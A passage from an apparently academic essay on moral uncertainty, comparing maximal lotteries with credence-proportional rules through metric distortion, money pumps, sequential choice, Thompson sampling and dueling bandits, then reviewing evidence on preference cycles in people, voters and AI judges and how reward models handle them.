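Nobody can measure their moral credences to within 0.002, so C's chance of 0.40 depends on a difference the manager cannot detect. By the maximal lottery's own standard, however, the mistake would be small, because if he hires A when his credences are really the earlier ones, A loses to C by only 0.002. The jump is more troubling for someone who thinks each view deserves a share of influence, because the third view loses all its influence at once.

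### Worst-case losses

Computer scientists compare voting rules by how bad their outcomes can be when voters report only rankings. In one version, each voter and each option is a point in space, and a voter's loss is her distance from the winner. A rule's metric distortion is the largest possible ratio of the expected total loss under the rule to the smallest total loss any option could give, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

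The two rules are almost equal by this measure. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) reports the earlier result that random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n voters. Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu proved in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) that maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3.

However, they do badly in opposite situations. Suppose 100 people are choosing between two library sites, X and Y, one kilometre apart.

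| Where people live | Total distance to X | Total distance to Y | Ratio, random dictatorship | Ratio, maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 at X, 1 almost halfway but nearer Y | 0.5 km | 99.5 km | 2.98 | 1 |
| 49 at X, 51 almost halfway but nearer Y | 25.5 km | 74.5 km | 1.98 | 2.92 |

In the first case, random dictatorship has a 0.01 chance of sending almost everyone a kilometre away. In the second, the maximal lottery selects Y because a bare majority prefers it, though only slightly. Charikar and colleagues show that this pattern is general, since maximal lotteries come close to their worst ratio only when nearly half the voters cluster around the best option.

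Because the two rules have different weaknesses, a mixture can do better than either. Charikar and colleagues achieved a distortion of 2.75271 by mixing maximal lotteries with a rule that picks a voter at random and chooses her favourite from a restricted set of options. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a later equal mixture, of maximal lotteries and another relative of random dictatorship, with a distortion of 2.5. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) gives the best bound so far, 2.1441, for a rule built on a generalisation of maximal lotteries. No rule that uses only rankings can have a distortion below about 2.1126.

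These results give little reason to prefer one lottery to the other, or to use either alone. The best deterministic rules also achieve a distortion of 3. Applying the results to moral uncertainty would require a common scale of loss for all the views, and people usually turn to lotteries because they lack one. The geometry also limits the stakes, because no voter can lose more from a switch between two options than the distance between them, which is the same for everyone. The model therefore can't represent a theory that treats one choice as a million times more important than other theories do.

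The table below compares the rules on the points where they differ, and on two where they agree.

| | Credence-proportional rule | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the compromise M | 0.2 | 1 |
| Always selects a Condorcet winner | No | Yes |
| Margin against A in the hiring example | −0.095 | 0 |
| Voters can gain by misreporting | No, if rankings have no ties | Yes |
| Merged groups keep a lottery both accept | Yes | Yes |
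| A clone leaves other options' chances alone | Yes | Yes |
| Clones divide their share as they would alone | No | Yes |
| Chance for a 0.49 view with two options | 0.49 | 0 |
| Largest change when 0.002 of credence moves, in the example above | 0.002 | 0.402 |
| Metric distortion | 3 − 2/n | 3 |

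## Repeated choices: money pumps, dominated sequences and learning

So far the manager has had one job to fill, but most people with moral doubts face a series of decisions. A rule that seems reasonable for each decision can still produce a bad series of choices. The best-known example is a money pump, a sequence of trades in which someone pays to end up with what they already had.

Suppose a recruitment agency has provisionally assigned C to the manager and charges £10 for each change. It offers to replace C with B, then B with A, then A with C. On all three of his moral views, £10 is a small price for a better applicant. If he follows his pairwise credences, he accepts every offer, because he thinks each new applicant is probably better than the one he has. He has then paid £30 to end up with C again, and the agency can repeat the same offers.

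A manager who follows the credence-proportional rule and draws a new moral view at each offer accepts the three offers with probabilities 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55, so the probability that he accepts all three in a row is about 0.29. If the agency repeats each offer until he accepts it, a full circuit takes 4.6 offers on average instead of three, but he still pays £30 for it.

The maximal lottery does not protect him if he applies it to one offer at a time. Each offer involves only two applicants, so the rule selects the one more likely to be better, and he accepts all three offers.

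### Paying to switch when there is no cycle

Someone who keeps redrawing can lose money even with two options. A critic of Jacobs's sortition model gave the example of two envelopes, one containing $10 and the other fake money. Your credence is 0.55 that the $10 is in one envelope and 0.45 that it is in the other. You pay $1 for either envelope, and then get 100 chances to pay another $1 to switch.

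If you draw by credence each time, you switch whenever the new draw differs from the last one, which has a probability of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. You would then expect to pay $49.50 in switching fees for an envelope worth at most $10. Even choosing the less likely envelope and keeping it has an expected profit of $3.50. The maximal lottery avoids this loss because it selects the more likely envelope every time.

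One reply is that the envelopes contain a fixed amount of money, whereas in the moral case each draw brings a different view of what the options are worth. The critic answered by replacing the fee with a minor wrong. Suppose the first option has a bad outcome on one theory, the second has a bad outcome on the other, and each switch is slightly wrong on both. If more than ten minor wrongs are worse than either bad outcome, a person who expects to switch about 50 times will almost certainly do worse on both theories than if she had kept either option.

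### Binding draws, foresight and plans

The simplest solution is to draw once and keep to the result. If the manager draws a moral view before the agency's first offer and follows it throughout, he pays at most £20 and ends up with that view's favourite applicant. Jacobs's periodic redraws reduce the number of switches but do not prevent them entirely.

Foresight can also reduce the fees. In the envelope example, only the envelope you hold at the end matters, and the last draw will determine which one that is, whatever you do now. You therefore have no reason to pay for an earlier switch, and your expected fees fall from $49.50 to about 50 cents. This saving depends on knowing which offer is the last. If every offer has a one-in-five chance of being the last, each switch is worth paying for according to the draw you are following at the time, and you can expect to spend about $2.50 in total.

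The manager can also use foresight by reasoning from the last choice to the first, which is called backward induction. He knows that if he had A at the third offer, he would pay to replace it with C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with C, so he refuses it and keeps B. He has paid £10 for an applicant he thinks is probably better than C, so he has not been exploited.

However, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that works on people who reason this way. For the manager, it would go as follows. He has C, and the agency tells him in advance about three offers:

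1. He can pay £10 to keep C and receive no more offers.
2. If he refuses, he can replace C with A for nothing.
3. If he refuses again, he can replace C with B for nothing.

At the third offer he would take B. So at the second he would be choosing between A and B, and would take A. At the first, then, he is choosing between A and paying £10 for C. He thinks C is probably better than A, so he pays. He could have kept C for free by refusing all three offers.

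A manager who redraws at each offer has at least a 0.25 probability of paying. On the view that ranks C first, the fee is worth paying because it protects him from his own later draws. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show that a longer version can take a million dollars from someone whose cyclic preferences stay the same despite small differences in price.

*Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes an earlier pump that also worked against people who use backward induction, but it relied on a persistent exploiter who repeated rejected offers. It required people to trust their own rationality even at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally. In the newer pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the argument needs only the weaker assumption that people who have chosen rationally so far will continue to do so.

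The manager could still escape by planning to refuse every offer and keeping to the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because it applies to each action separately. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson goes further and rejects six versions of it. His main objections are these:

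- If the manager keeps to the plan although he prefers to abandon it, he acts irrationally at that moment, since his preferences already include everything he cares about.
- If he changes his preferences to fit the plan, he concedes that there was something wrong with the original ones.
- If the plan makes him unable to deviate, he has an extra option that the original case did not include, and it could be too expensive to be worth using.
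- If he values keeping to the plan for its own sake, he needs a reason to care about a past decision once the reasons for making it no longer apply.

The last objection also covers someone who says that paying for C is worse if he could have had C for nothing. Gustafsson replies that a lost chance to keep C for nothing is a sunk cost and cannot justify a preference. Like Broome, he has to limit which differences between outcomes can count.

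These are good objections to the claim that cyclic preferences are harmless, but the manager need not claim that. He is certain that the true ranking is transitive and only wants to know what to do until he finds out what it is. If he can easily ask a colleague to make one draw and send the contract, the third objection gives him no reason to avoid the lottery. The money pump shows that he should not apply the pairwise rule to one offer after another, but it does not settle whether he should use a lottery or a deterministic rule for the whole series.

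### A series that every theory ranks lower

A single binding draw stops the money pump, but it does not solve a related problem, which led Gustafsson to give up My Favourite Theory. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. A new paper is about to raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. Her choice will depend on the paper, and its two options, here called bold and safe, have these values:

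| The paper supports | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option whichever theory the paper supports. If theory 1 is true, the paper supports it with probability 0.6, so the expected value of always choosing the bold option is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The figures for theory 2 are the same. She can therefore see in advance that always choosing the safe option is better on both theories. She needs no common scale for this, because she compares the plans on one theory at a time.

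Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option has the same fault. So do the Borda rule, variance normalisation and Lockhart's method of equalising the gap between best and worst, if applied only to the options available at the time. With two options, all of these rules favour whichever theory has more credence.

He does not test the two lotteries, but their results can be calculated. The maximal lottery also selects the bold option both times, so it does as badly as My Favourite Theory. If she draws after reading the paper, the credence-proportional rule selects the bold option with probability 0.6. On theory 1, this draw is worth 4.6 when the paper supports theory 1 and 2.2 when it supports theory 2, for a weighted average of 3.64.

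| Method | Expected value on each theory |
|---|---|
| Safe option every time | 4.00 |
| One credence-proportional draw before the paper appears | 3.70 |
| A new credence-proportional draw after the paper appears | 3.64 |
| Maximal lottery, or My Favourite Theory | 3.40 |

Even the binding draw is worse on both theories than always choosing the safe option. She takes the bold option when the paper supports the theory she drew, which gains 1 on that theory and loses 3 on the other. The same ranking holds whenever the paper moves her credences by less than 0.25.

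It may seem odd for the available options to depend on which theory a philosophy paper supports. In Gustafsson's second version, a coin toss instead decides which of two choices the agent faces. Each choice has a safe option worth 6 on both theories and a bold option worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other. If her credences again move to 0.6 and 0.4, My Favourite Theory and the maximal lottery each have an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing safely. Redrawing gives 5.06, so it is the worst of the three methods in this version.

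She might avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan before the paper appears. In the first version, the Borda rule applied to plans selects the safe option both times. The maximal lottery permits that plan, but it also permits a coin toss between "bold only if the paper supports theory 1" and "bold only if it supports theory 2", which is worth only 3.7 on each theory. Gustafsson objects to any such planning because it would require her to ignore new moral evidence and would give one moment special authority over later ones. The first objection seems too strong, since she has considered the paper's possible findings and still found the safe plan better on both theories. The second is harder to answer, because a person who had made no plan would choose differently in the same situation.

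Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem even if the exchange rate between the theories is arbitrary. Suppose one unit on theory 2 counts as k units on theory 1. The bold option has the higher average only if k is below 0.5 when the paper supports theory 1, and only if k is above 2 when it supports theory 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so the person never follows the worse plan as long as she keeps the rate fixed. Gustafsson concludes that this may make averaging the best approach available, although he thinks the rates are arbitrary. His argument is the strongest reason in this debate to adopt a common scale, since it doesn't assume that one exists.

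### How much to decide at once

Newberry and Ord admit that their moral parliament has the same problem. If its delegates vote on each pair of options separately, they can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which Newberry and Ord call a major theoretical defect. As in Jenny's case, the delegates also cannot trade one decision for another, so separate votes can produce a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than another available series.

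Combining decisions reduces the problem, which would disappear if the delegates considered every choice the person will ever face. But nobody can list all those choices, let alone work out what a hundred imaginary delegates would agree about them. Newberry and Ord accept the dilemma that narrow decisions risk inconsistency, while one decision covering everything gives almost no practical guidance. They recommend using the parliament where it seems appropriate, such as for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options. This reduces the risk of a bad series of choices, but a person may not notice which of her decisions are connected until she has made some of them.

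Deciding everything at once also does not remove cycles among the plans. If the manager's three moral views ranked three complete plans for his life the way they now rank the applicants, he would still need a rule for choosing among them. He would use that rule only once, though, so nobody could exploit him afterwards.

Newberry and Ord connect the problem to Nick Beckstead's 2013 result about uncertainty over facts. The result concerns a series of gambles, each with a much larger prize than the one before and a very slightly lower chance of winning it. Someone with transitive preferences who always prefers the next gamble must prefer a minute chance of an astronomical prize to a nearly certain large prize. Newberry and Ord call this recklessness, and it is the counterpart of letting a theory with very little credence but enormous stakes decide everything. Someone who stops at some point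 is timid, because she turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to give up transitivity.

They infer that avoiding fanaticism almost requires intransitivity, though they also suggest looking for timid approaches to moral uncertainty. The comparison makes the lotteries' failures less surprising, but it doesn't excuse them. My Favourite Theory is neither fanatical nor cyclic if the favourite theory is neither, and one could call it timid, since the stakes on other theories can't affect its advice. Gustafsson's example still applies to it.

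### Where matching credences has an advantage

Redrawing can be useful when choices provide evidence about which option is best. Suppose a doctor has a long series of patients and two treatments. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients. Treatment 2 is new, and she has a credence of 0.3 that it cures 90% and 0.7 that it cures 40%. Its expected cure rate is 55%, so if she always chooses the treatment with the higher expected rate, she will never try it or find out whether it is better.

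Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, deals with this problem by repeating three steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis with probability equal to one's current credence in it.
2. Choose the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the result and update the credences by Bayes's rule.

The doctor therefore gives the first patient treatment 2 with a probability of 0.3. If the patient recovers, her credence that treatment 2 is the better one becomes

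(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

and if the patient does not recover, it becomes

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07.

She uses the new figure for the next patient. If she draws treatment 1, her credence stays at 0.3 because she already knows how well that treatment works. Over time she will almost always use the better treatment, because her credence in it will approach 1.

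In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014), Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy give "probability matching" as another name for the method and prove limits on how much it can lose. Regret is the difference between the reward a person would have received by always choosing the best option and the reward she actually receives. As *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) summarises their result, expected regret over T choices is at most

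√(Γ × H × T)

Here H is the entropy of her initial credences about which option is best, which measures her uncertainty. Γ is the average information ratio, which divides the square of the expected regret from one choice by the information that choice provides about the best option. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret incurred for each bit of information.

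For two options with rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most 1 under Thompson sampling. With credences of 0.3 and 0.7, H is about 0.61, so the bound for 1,000 patients is about 25 lost cures. The table compares this bound with two methods that do not learn.

| Method | Expected cures lost over 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Always use treatment 1 | 90 |
| Match the initial credences, without updating | 105 |
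| Thompson sampling | At most about 25 |

Matching without learning is the worst of the three. The advantage comes from trying treatment 2 and using the results, and the draw is only a convenient way to decide how often to try it. Some deterministic methods have similar guarantees, such as choosing the option whose highest plausible value, given the evidence so far, is greatest. The calculation assumes that switching costs nothing, unlike in the envelope example.

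### Learning from comparisons that form a cycle

Sometimes a learner observes comparisons rather than rewards. For example, a search engine can mix two rankings of web pages and learn which ranking a user prefers from the results they click on. In the general problem, which computer scientists call "dueling bandits", a learner repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best option.

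Most early work assumed that one option beats all the others, but such an option may not exist. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) instead propose a solution they call a von Neumann winner. This is the maximal lottery when the margin of one option over another is its chance of winning a duel between them minus its chance of losing. If a random member of the hundred voters who match the manager's credences decided each duel, the learner's target would be the manager's own maximal lottery.

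The simplest of their methods runs two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. In each round, both copies pick an option, and a duel between the two options decides which copy receives a reward and which a penalty. Each copy learns to pick options that do well against the other's choices, and the average of one copy's choices approaches the maximal lottery. The learner does not need to know the margins in advance or assume that preferences are transitive.

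Dudík and colleagues also allow the best option to depend on context, such as what a user is searching for. The learner then compares policies, which are rules for choosing an option in each context. With K options, N policies and T rounds, they prove that regret is at most proportional to

√(K × T × ln(N/δ))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Regret here measures how much better the best single policy would have done against the options the learner picked. Since the bound grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches 0, even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. This method is impractical for very large sets of policies, because its running time grows with N. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes their alternative, which computes an approximate winner by solving a much more compact game.

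Under this guarantee, no policy beats the learned lottery by more than a small margin. The learned probabilities may still be far from the true ones, which are very sensitive to small errors near the edge of a cycle.

Randomising also serves a different purpose here than in Thompson sampling. The doctor draws lots because she is still unsure which treatment is better, and does so less as she learns. In a cycle among voters, the learner can know every margin exactly and still need the lottery, because every option loses to another.

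### Whether moral choices provide evidence

The manager's case for redrawing depends on whether hiring someone tells him which moral view is true. He may discover that B is good at the job or that C has left after a month, but these facts do not show whether qualifications matter more than compassion. If nothing he observes changes his credences in the three views, he is like the doctor who matches her initial credences without updating them. In Gustafsson's examples, too, the moral evidence does not depend on the person's choice, because it comes from a new paper that she can read whatever she has chosen.

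Some people think they can learn about a moral view by acting on it. A person who follows a demanding theory for a month may find its requirements more convincing than she expected, or may discover implications she cannot accept. Suppose she would find the theory convincing with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. Finding it convincing would then raise her credence from 0.50 to about 0.55, and independent evidence of this kind could add up over many trials.

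But she has no obvious way to check the figures of 0.6 and 0.5. The doctor can see whether a patient recovers, whereas a person who judges a moral theory by her reactions can check them only against her other moral judgements. Living by a theory may also make it seem more convincing whether or not it is true, in which case her reactions are not evidence at all. She could often learn as much by imagining the case, reading about it or talking to the people affected. A wrong choice made only to gain moral insight could also harm someone else. The evidence about a group's preferences is much better, because its members can report their comparisons directly.

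## How often cycles occur in people, groups and AI judges

Most of the argument about lotteries concerns cycles, so its practical importance depends partly on how common they are. Little direct evidence exists on how often moral credences form cycles. Most of the evidence on cycles comes from experiments on people's choices, the mathematics of voting, and tests of AI judges, which are language models that compare responses.

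### Transitive rankings behind cyclic choices

People often choose differently when they face the same two options again, which makes cycles hard to identify. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. Her choices look cyclic, but each one follows a transitive ranking by distance, because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place.

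The random utility model describes choices of this kind. Each time a person chooses, she has a transitive ranking in mind and picks whichever option it places higher. Her ranking can change from one choice to the next. The probability that she chooses A over B is therefore the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. The manager's pairwise credences are calculated the same way, using credences in moral views instead of probabilities of rankings.

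The manager's three credences could not add up to more than 2, because a transitive ranking makes at most two of the claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" true. It also makes at least one of them true, so any mixture of such rankings must satisfy the triangle condition:

1 ≤ q(A,B) + q(B,C) + q(C,A) ≤ 2

With up to five options, choice probabilities that meet this condition for every set of three always fit some mixture of rankings. With six or more, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

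In the hiring example, the sum is exactly 2, the highest it can be without a cyclic view. Of the six possible rankings of three applicants, ABC, BCA and CAB each make two of the claims true, and the other three make one true. So the sum is 1 plus the total credence in ABC, BCA and CAB, and the manager has all his credence in those three. A cycle in pairwise credences, or in someone's usual choices, is therefore evidence of a cyclic preference only if it breaks the triangle condition.

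Choices can also break the condition without forming a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His usual choices are transitive, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce these percentages.

Researchers who train reward models use the same name for a narrower model. In the version that Halpern and colleagues describe, each response has a fixed score, and the probability of preferring one to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The response with the higher score wins more than half the time, so a majority cycle is impossible.

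### Tversky's gambles

The classic evidence for cyclic preferences is an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. In a version with modern prices, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24 as the prize falls from $28.00 to $22.40. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 will choose the larger prize in every neighbouring pair. But the difference between the first and last gambles is too large to ignore, so she may choose the smaller prize there, which makes her preferences cyclic.

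Tversky screened 18 volunteers and tested the eight who seemed most likely to choose in cycles. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, and he treated the gamble a person chose more often in each pair as the one she preferred. Some of the resulting preferences were cyclic.

The adviser's case shows why this method is unreliable, and Tversky's statistics were also weak. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct test and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested Tversky's data against the triangle condition. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one significantly. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, although it did not include the random utility model among the alternatives.

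Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 data sets, only two violated the triangle condition significantly, both from the same person. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. They also found that counting cycles alone is misleading. One of the two significant violations contained 29 cyclic triples out of a possible 100. Twelve data sets that passed the test contained more cyclic triples than that, and six of those twelve fitted the model perfectly.

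These results undermine Tversky's evidence, but they do not show that people never have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone has a cyclic preference on 20% of occasions and is otherwise equally likely to have any of the six rankings. Her choice probabilities sum to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8, which satisfies the triangle condition. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture containing cyclic preferences might fit the same data, but they prefer the simpler model because it already fits so well.

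Birnbaum (2021) ran an experiment better suited to finding occasional cycles. He gave 22 people each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, and used the repetitions to estimate how often they made mistakes. Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time.

He used gambles designed to produce cycles in anyone who chooses whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome. Nissan-Rozen's two conditions require this rule when someone is certain how the outcomes rank, as in his case of the three villages. According to a later paper on *dominance and transitivity*, only one of the seven people behaved as the rule predicts. The other six chose intransitively in at least one set of three gambles. Few people seem to follow the rule when they choose between gambles for money. This is some evidence against the rule as a description of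 how people think, but not as advice. People can also choose consistently but badly. Two participants whose other choices were almost perfectly transitive picked an obviously worse gamble all 60 times they could.

### Moral choices

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, applies similar methods to the moral preferences of 28 people. It compares three models:

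| Model | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One fixed transitive ranking, with errors | Fits all 28 people |
| Weak utility with few errors | The same, but choices are highly consistent | Performs poorly |
| Random utility | Transitive rankings that vary between choices | Fits all 28 people |

A Bayesian comparison favoured the random utility model. People's moral choices varied a lot, but not in a way that required cyclic preferences.

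The weak utility model fit well, which also matters for the manager's case. In that model, a person chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time, so her usual choices cannot form a cycle. If the manager drew one of his moral views at random before each choice, his choices would fit the random utility model but not the weak utility model. None of the 28 people clearly showed this pattern, so cycles like his may be uncommon even among people whose moral choices vary.

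But the study cannot show that cycles are rare. If one person in ten had an obvious cycle, a random sample of 28 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Weak cycles are also hard to detect. If someone chooses C over A with a probability of 0.55, then in 41% of experiments with 20 repetitions they will choose C no more than half the time, and the cycle will not appear in the data.

Choice frequencies are also not enough to infer a person's credences. Suppose two managers have the credences in the hiring example. One draws a moral view for each choice, so he chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 75%, and C over A 55%. The other always chooses the applicant who is more likely to be better, so his three figures are all 100% and sum to 3, the largest possible violation of the triangle condition. An experimenter would conclude that only the second manager has a cyclic preference,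 though both have the same credences. The study is therefore good evidence that its participants did not behave like the second manager. They may have had no cyclic credences, or they may have had them and dealt with them in another way.

Another study, *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people how many civilians should be sacrificed in 21 versions of a war dilemma. It tested their answers against the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and concluded that the judgments were rational and coherent. But numbers of civilians have a natural order, which may make it easier to be consistent than in a choice like the manager's, where no single quantity ranks the applicants. The evidence so far fits Hanson's view, in the Overcoming Bias post, that apparent moral cycles are mostly errors, but it fits uncertainty over transitive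 rankings equally well.

### How likely a majority cycle is

For groups, we can calculate the chance of a majority cycle if voters rank the options at random. Three voters ranking three options have 6³, or 216, possible combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only if their three rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. The three voters can hold each set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle.

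With a very large number of voters, the chance is

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

or about 8.8%. The formula treats the three majority margins as normally distributed. The correlation between any two of them, taken around the cycle, is −1/3, because a voter who prefers A to B is less likely than others to prefer B to C.

The figure for three voters also applies to one person who divides her credence among three moral views, with less than half in each. If the views' rankings of three options are independent and random, her pairwise credences form a cycle 1 time in 18. If she has more than half her credence in one view, a cycle is impossible, because every pairwise comparison matches that view's ranking.

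More options make cycles more likely. Thirty options can be split into ten separate groups of three. With three voters and random rankings, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, so the chance of a cycle in at least one of them is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 options, the chance is above 99%. This matters for language models because they can produce a very large number of responses to the same question. But a cycle among poor options does no harm if another option beats them all.

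The first reason to expect fewer cycles in a real electorate is that voters often agree about how the options relate to one another. Suppose A is on the left, C is on the right, and B is in between, so nobody ranks B last. Anyone who prefers A to B must then rank them ABC. If a majority prefers A to B, the same majority prefers B to C and A to C, so there is no cycle. The same argument applies if a majority prefers C to B. If neither A nor C beats B, there is no cycle either.

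A similar argument shows that no cycle is possible if one of the three options is never ranked first. A person's credences over three options can therefore form a cycle only if she gives some credence to each option being the best and some to each being the worst. The judge in the earlier example has no cycle because none of her views ranks a retrial last. This condition does not rule out a cycle for the manager, because each of his applicants is best on one view and worst on another.

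The second reason is that large electorates are rarely so evenly balanced. Suppose 5% of 10,000 voters rank the options ABC, and the rest rank them at random. A's expected lead over C is 500 votes, with a standard deviation of about 97. A cycle could occur only if C beat A, or if C beat B and B beat A, and the chance of this is less than one in a million. But if voters are divided in the same proportions as the manager's credences, a larger random sample of them is more likely to show the cycle.

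Regenwetter and colleagues re-analysed data pooled across participants, and their results fit this picture of groups. Of 107 data sets, 12 violated the triangle condition, which any mixture of transitive rankings satisfies, and only four did so significantly. The groups' choices therefore gave no good evidence that individuals had cyclic preferences. The results don't show how often majority preferences were cyclic, because a Condorcet cycle can also satisfy the triangle condition.

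### AI judges

Developers now often use a language model to decide which of two responses is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges on AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions including coding problems and requests for information. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' responses in pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts were not transitive.

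| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| First much better than second, second much better than third | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First much better than second, second close to third | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| First close to second, second much better than third | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| First close to second, second close to third | 8.45% | 20.87% |

If a judge tossed a coin for every comparison, its verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time. The weaker judge did little better. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts depended on which response came first, a fault called position bias. Most of its cycles are therefore unlikely to reflect any stable view about which responses are better.

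Occasional errors could explain the stronger judge's low rates of cycles. In the simple model of random mistakes described earlier, errors in about 4% to 9% of comparisons would produce the same number of cycles. Position bias also contributed to the cycles. Showing each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced this judge's non-transitive verdicts by 17% to 44%.

But some cycles remained even on instructions where the order of the responses didn't change any of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the responses are similar in quality. If so, these cycles resemble Temkin's fireplaces, where the relevant criteria also seem to change with the comparison. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly or identify the criteria.

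Even a stable cycle would not show that a judge's underlying assessments are cyclic. Xu and colleagues take the judge's preference from the probabilities it assigns to each possible verdict, and count a cycle if the favoured verdicts in the three comparisons form one. Probabilities of 0.55 for A over B, B over C and C over A would count. But their sum is 1.65, well within the triangle condition, so a judge that was unsure which of several consistent rankings was right could produce them. These probabilities are closer to credences than a person's choices are, but they may not be well calibrated, and most of the instructions were not about morality.

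Xu and colleagues found that asking an AI judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made non-transitive verdicts more common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the same pattern in judges that compared responses in pairs, even though reasoning made them more accurate. It also found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In Xu and colleagues' tests, giving the judge a checklist of criteria made non-transitive verdicts slightly less common, while allowing it to declare a tie made them more common. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the improvement from changing prompts as limited.

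All these judges are old by the standards of late 2026. The stronger judge had fewer cycles in both comparisons, so current models may have fewer still. But researchers still treat cycles as a problem. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes two proposed remedies: combining rankings from several judges, and aggregating a judge's probabilities instead of its individual verdicts.

Averaging over many instructions removes most of the inconsistency. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge 20 models, showing it each pair in both orders, and found no cycles in the average results across the set. The averages still did not fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were tied, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so on a single scale GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%. Small differences like this were enough to change rankings that compared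 every model with one fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent was used.

Someone who wants to know which model is best overall can therefore largely ignore cycles, provided she compares each model with many others. But averaging can't remove a cycle in a judge's choices among three answers to a single moral question, so the winner may depend on which two answers the judge compares first.

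## What reward models and group decision rules do with cycles

Developers train language models partly on people's comparisons between responses. When those people disagree, their majorities can form a cycle, and the training method has to turn it into some pattern of answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works like this:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
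2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score.
3. They adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

q(A,B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

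Equal scores give a share of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73.

Suppose A, B and C are now three responses to one prompt, and people are divided in the same proportions as the manager's credences. Majorities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55 then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because numbers cannot be ordered in a cycle.

### When one score per response is enough

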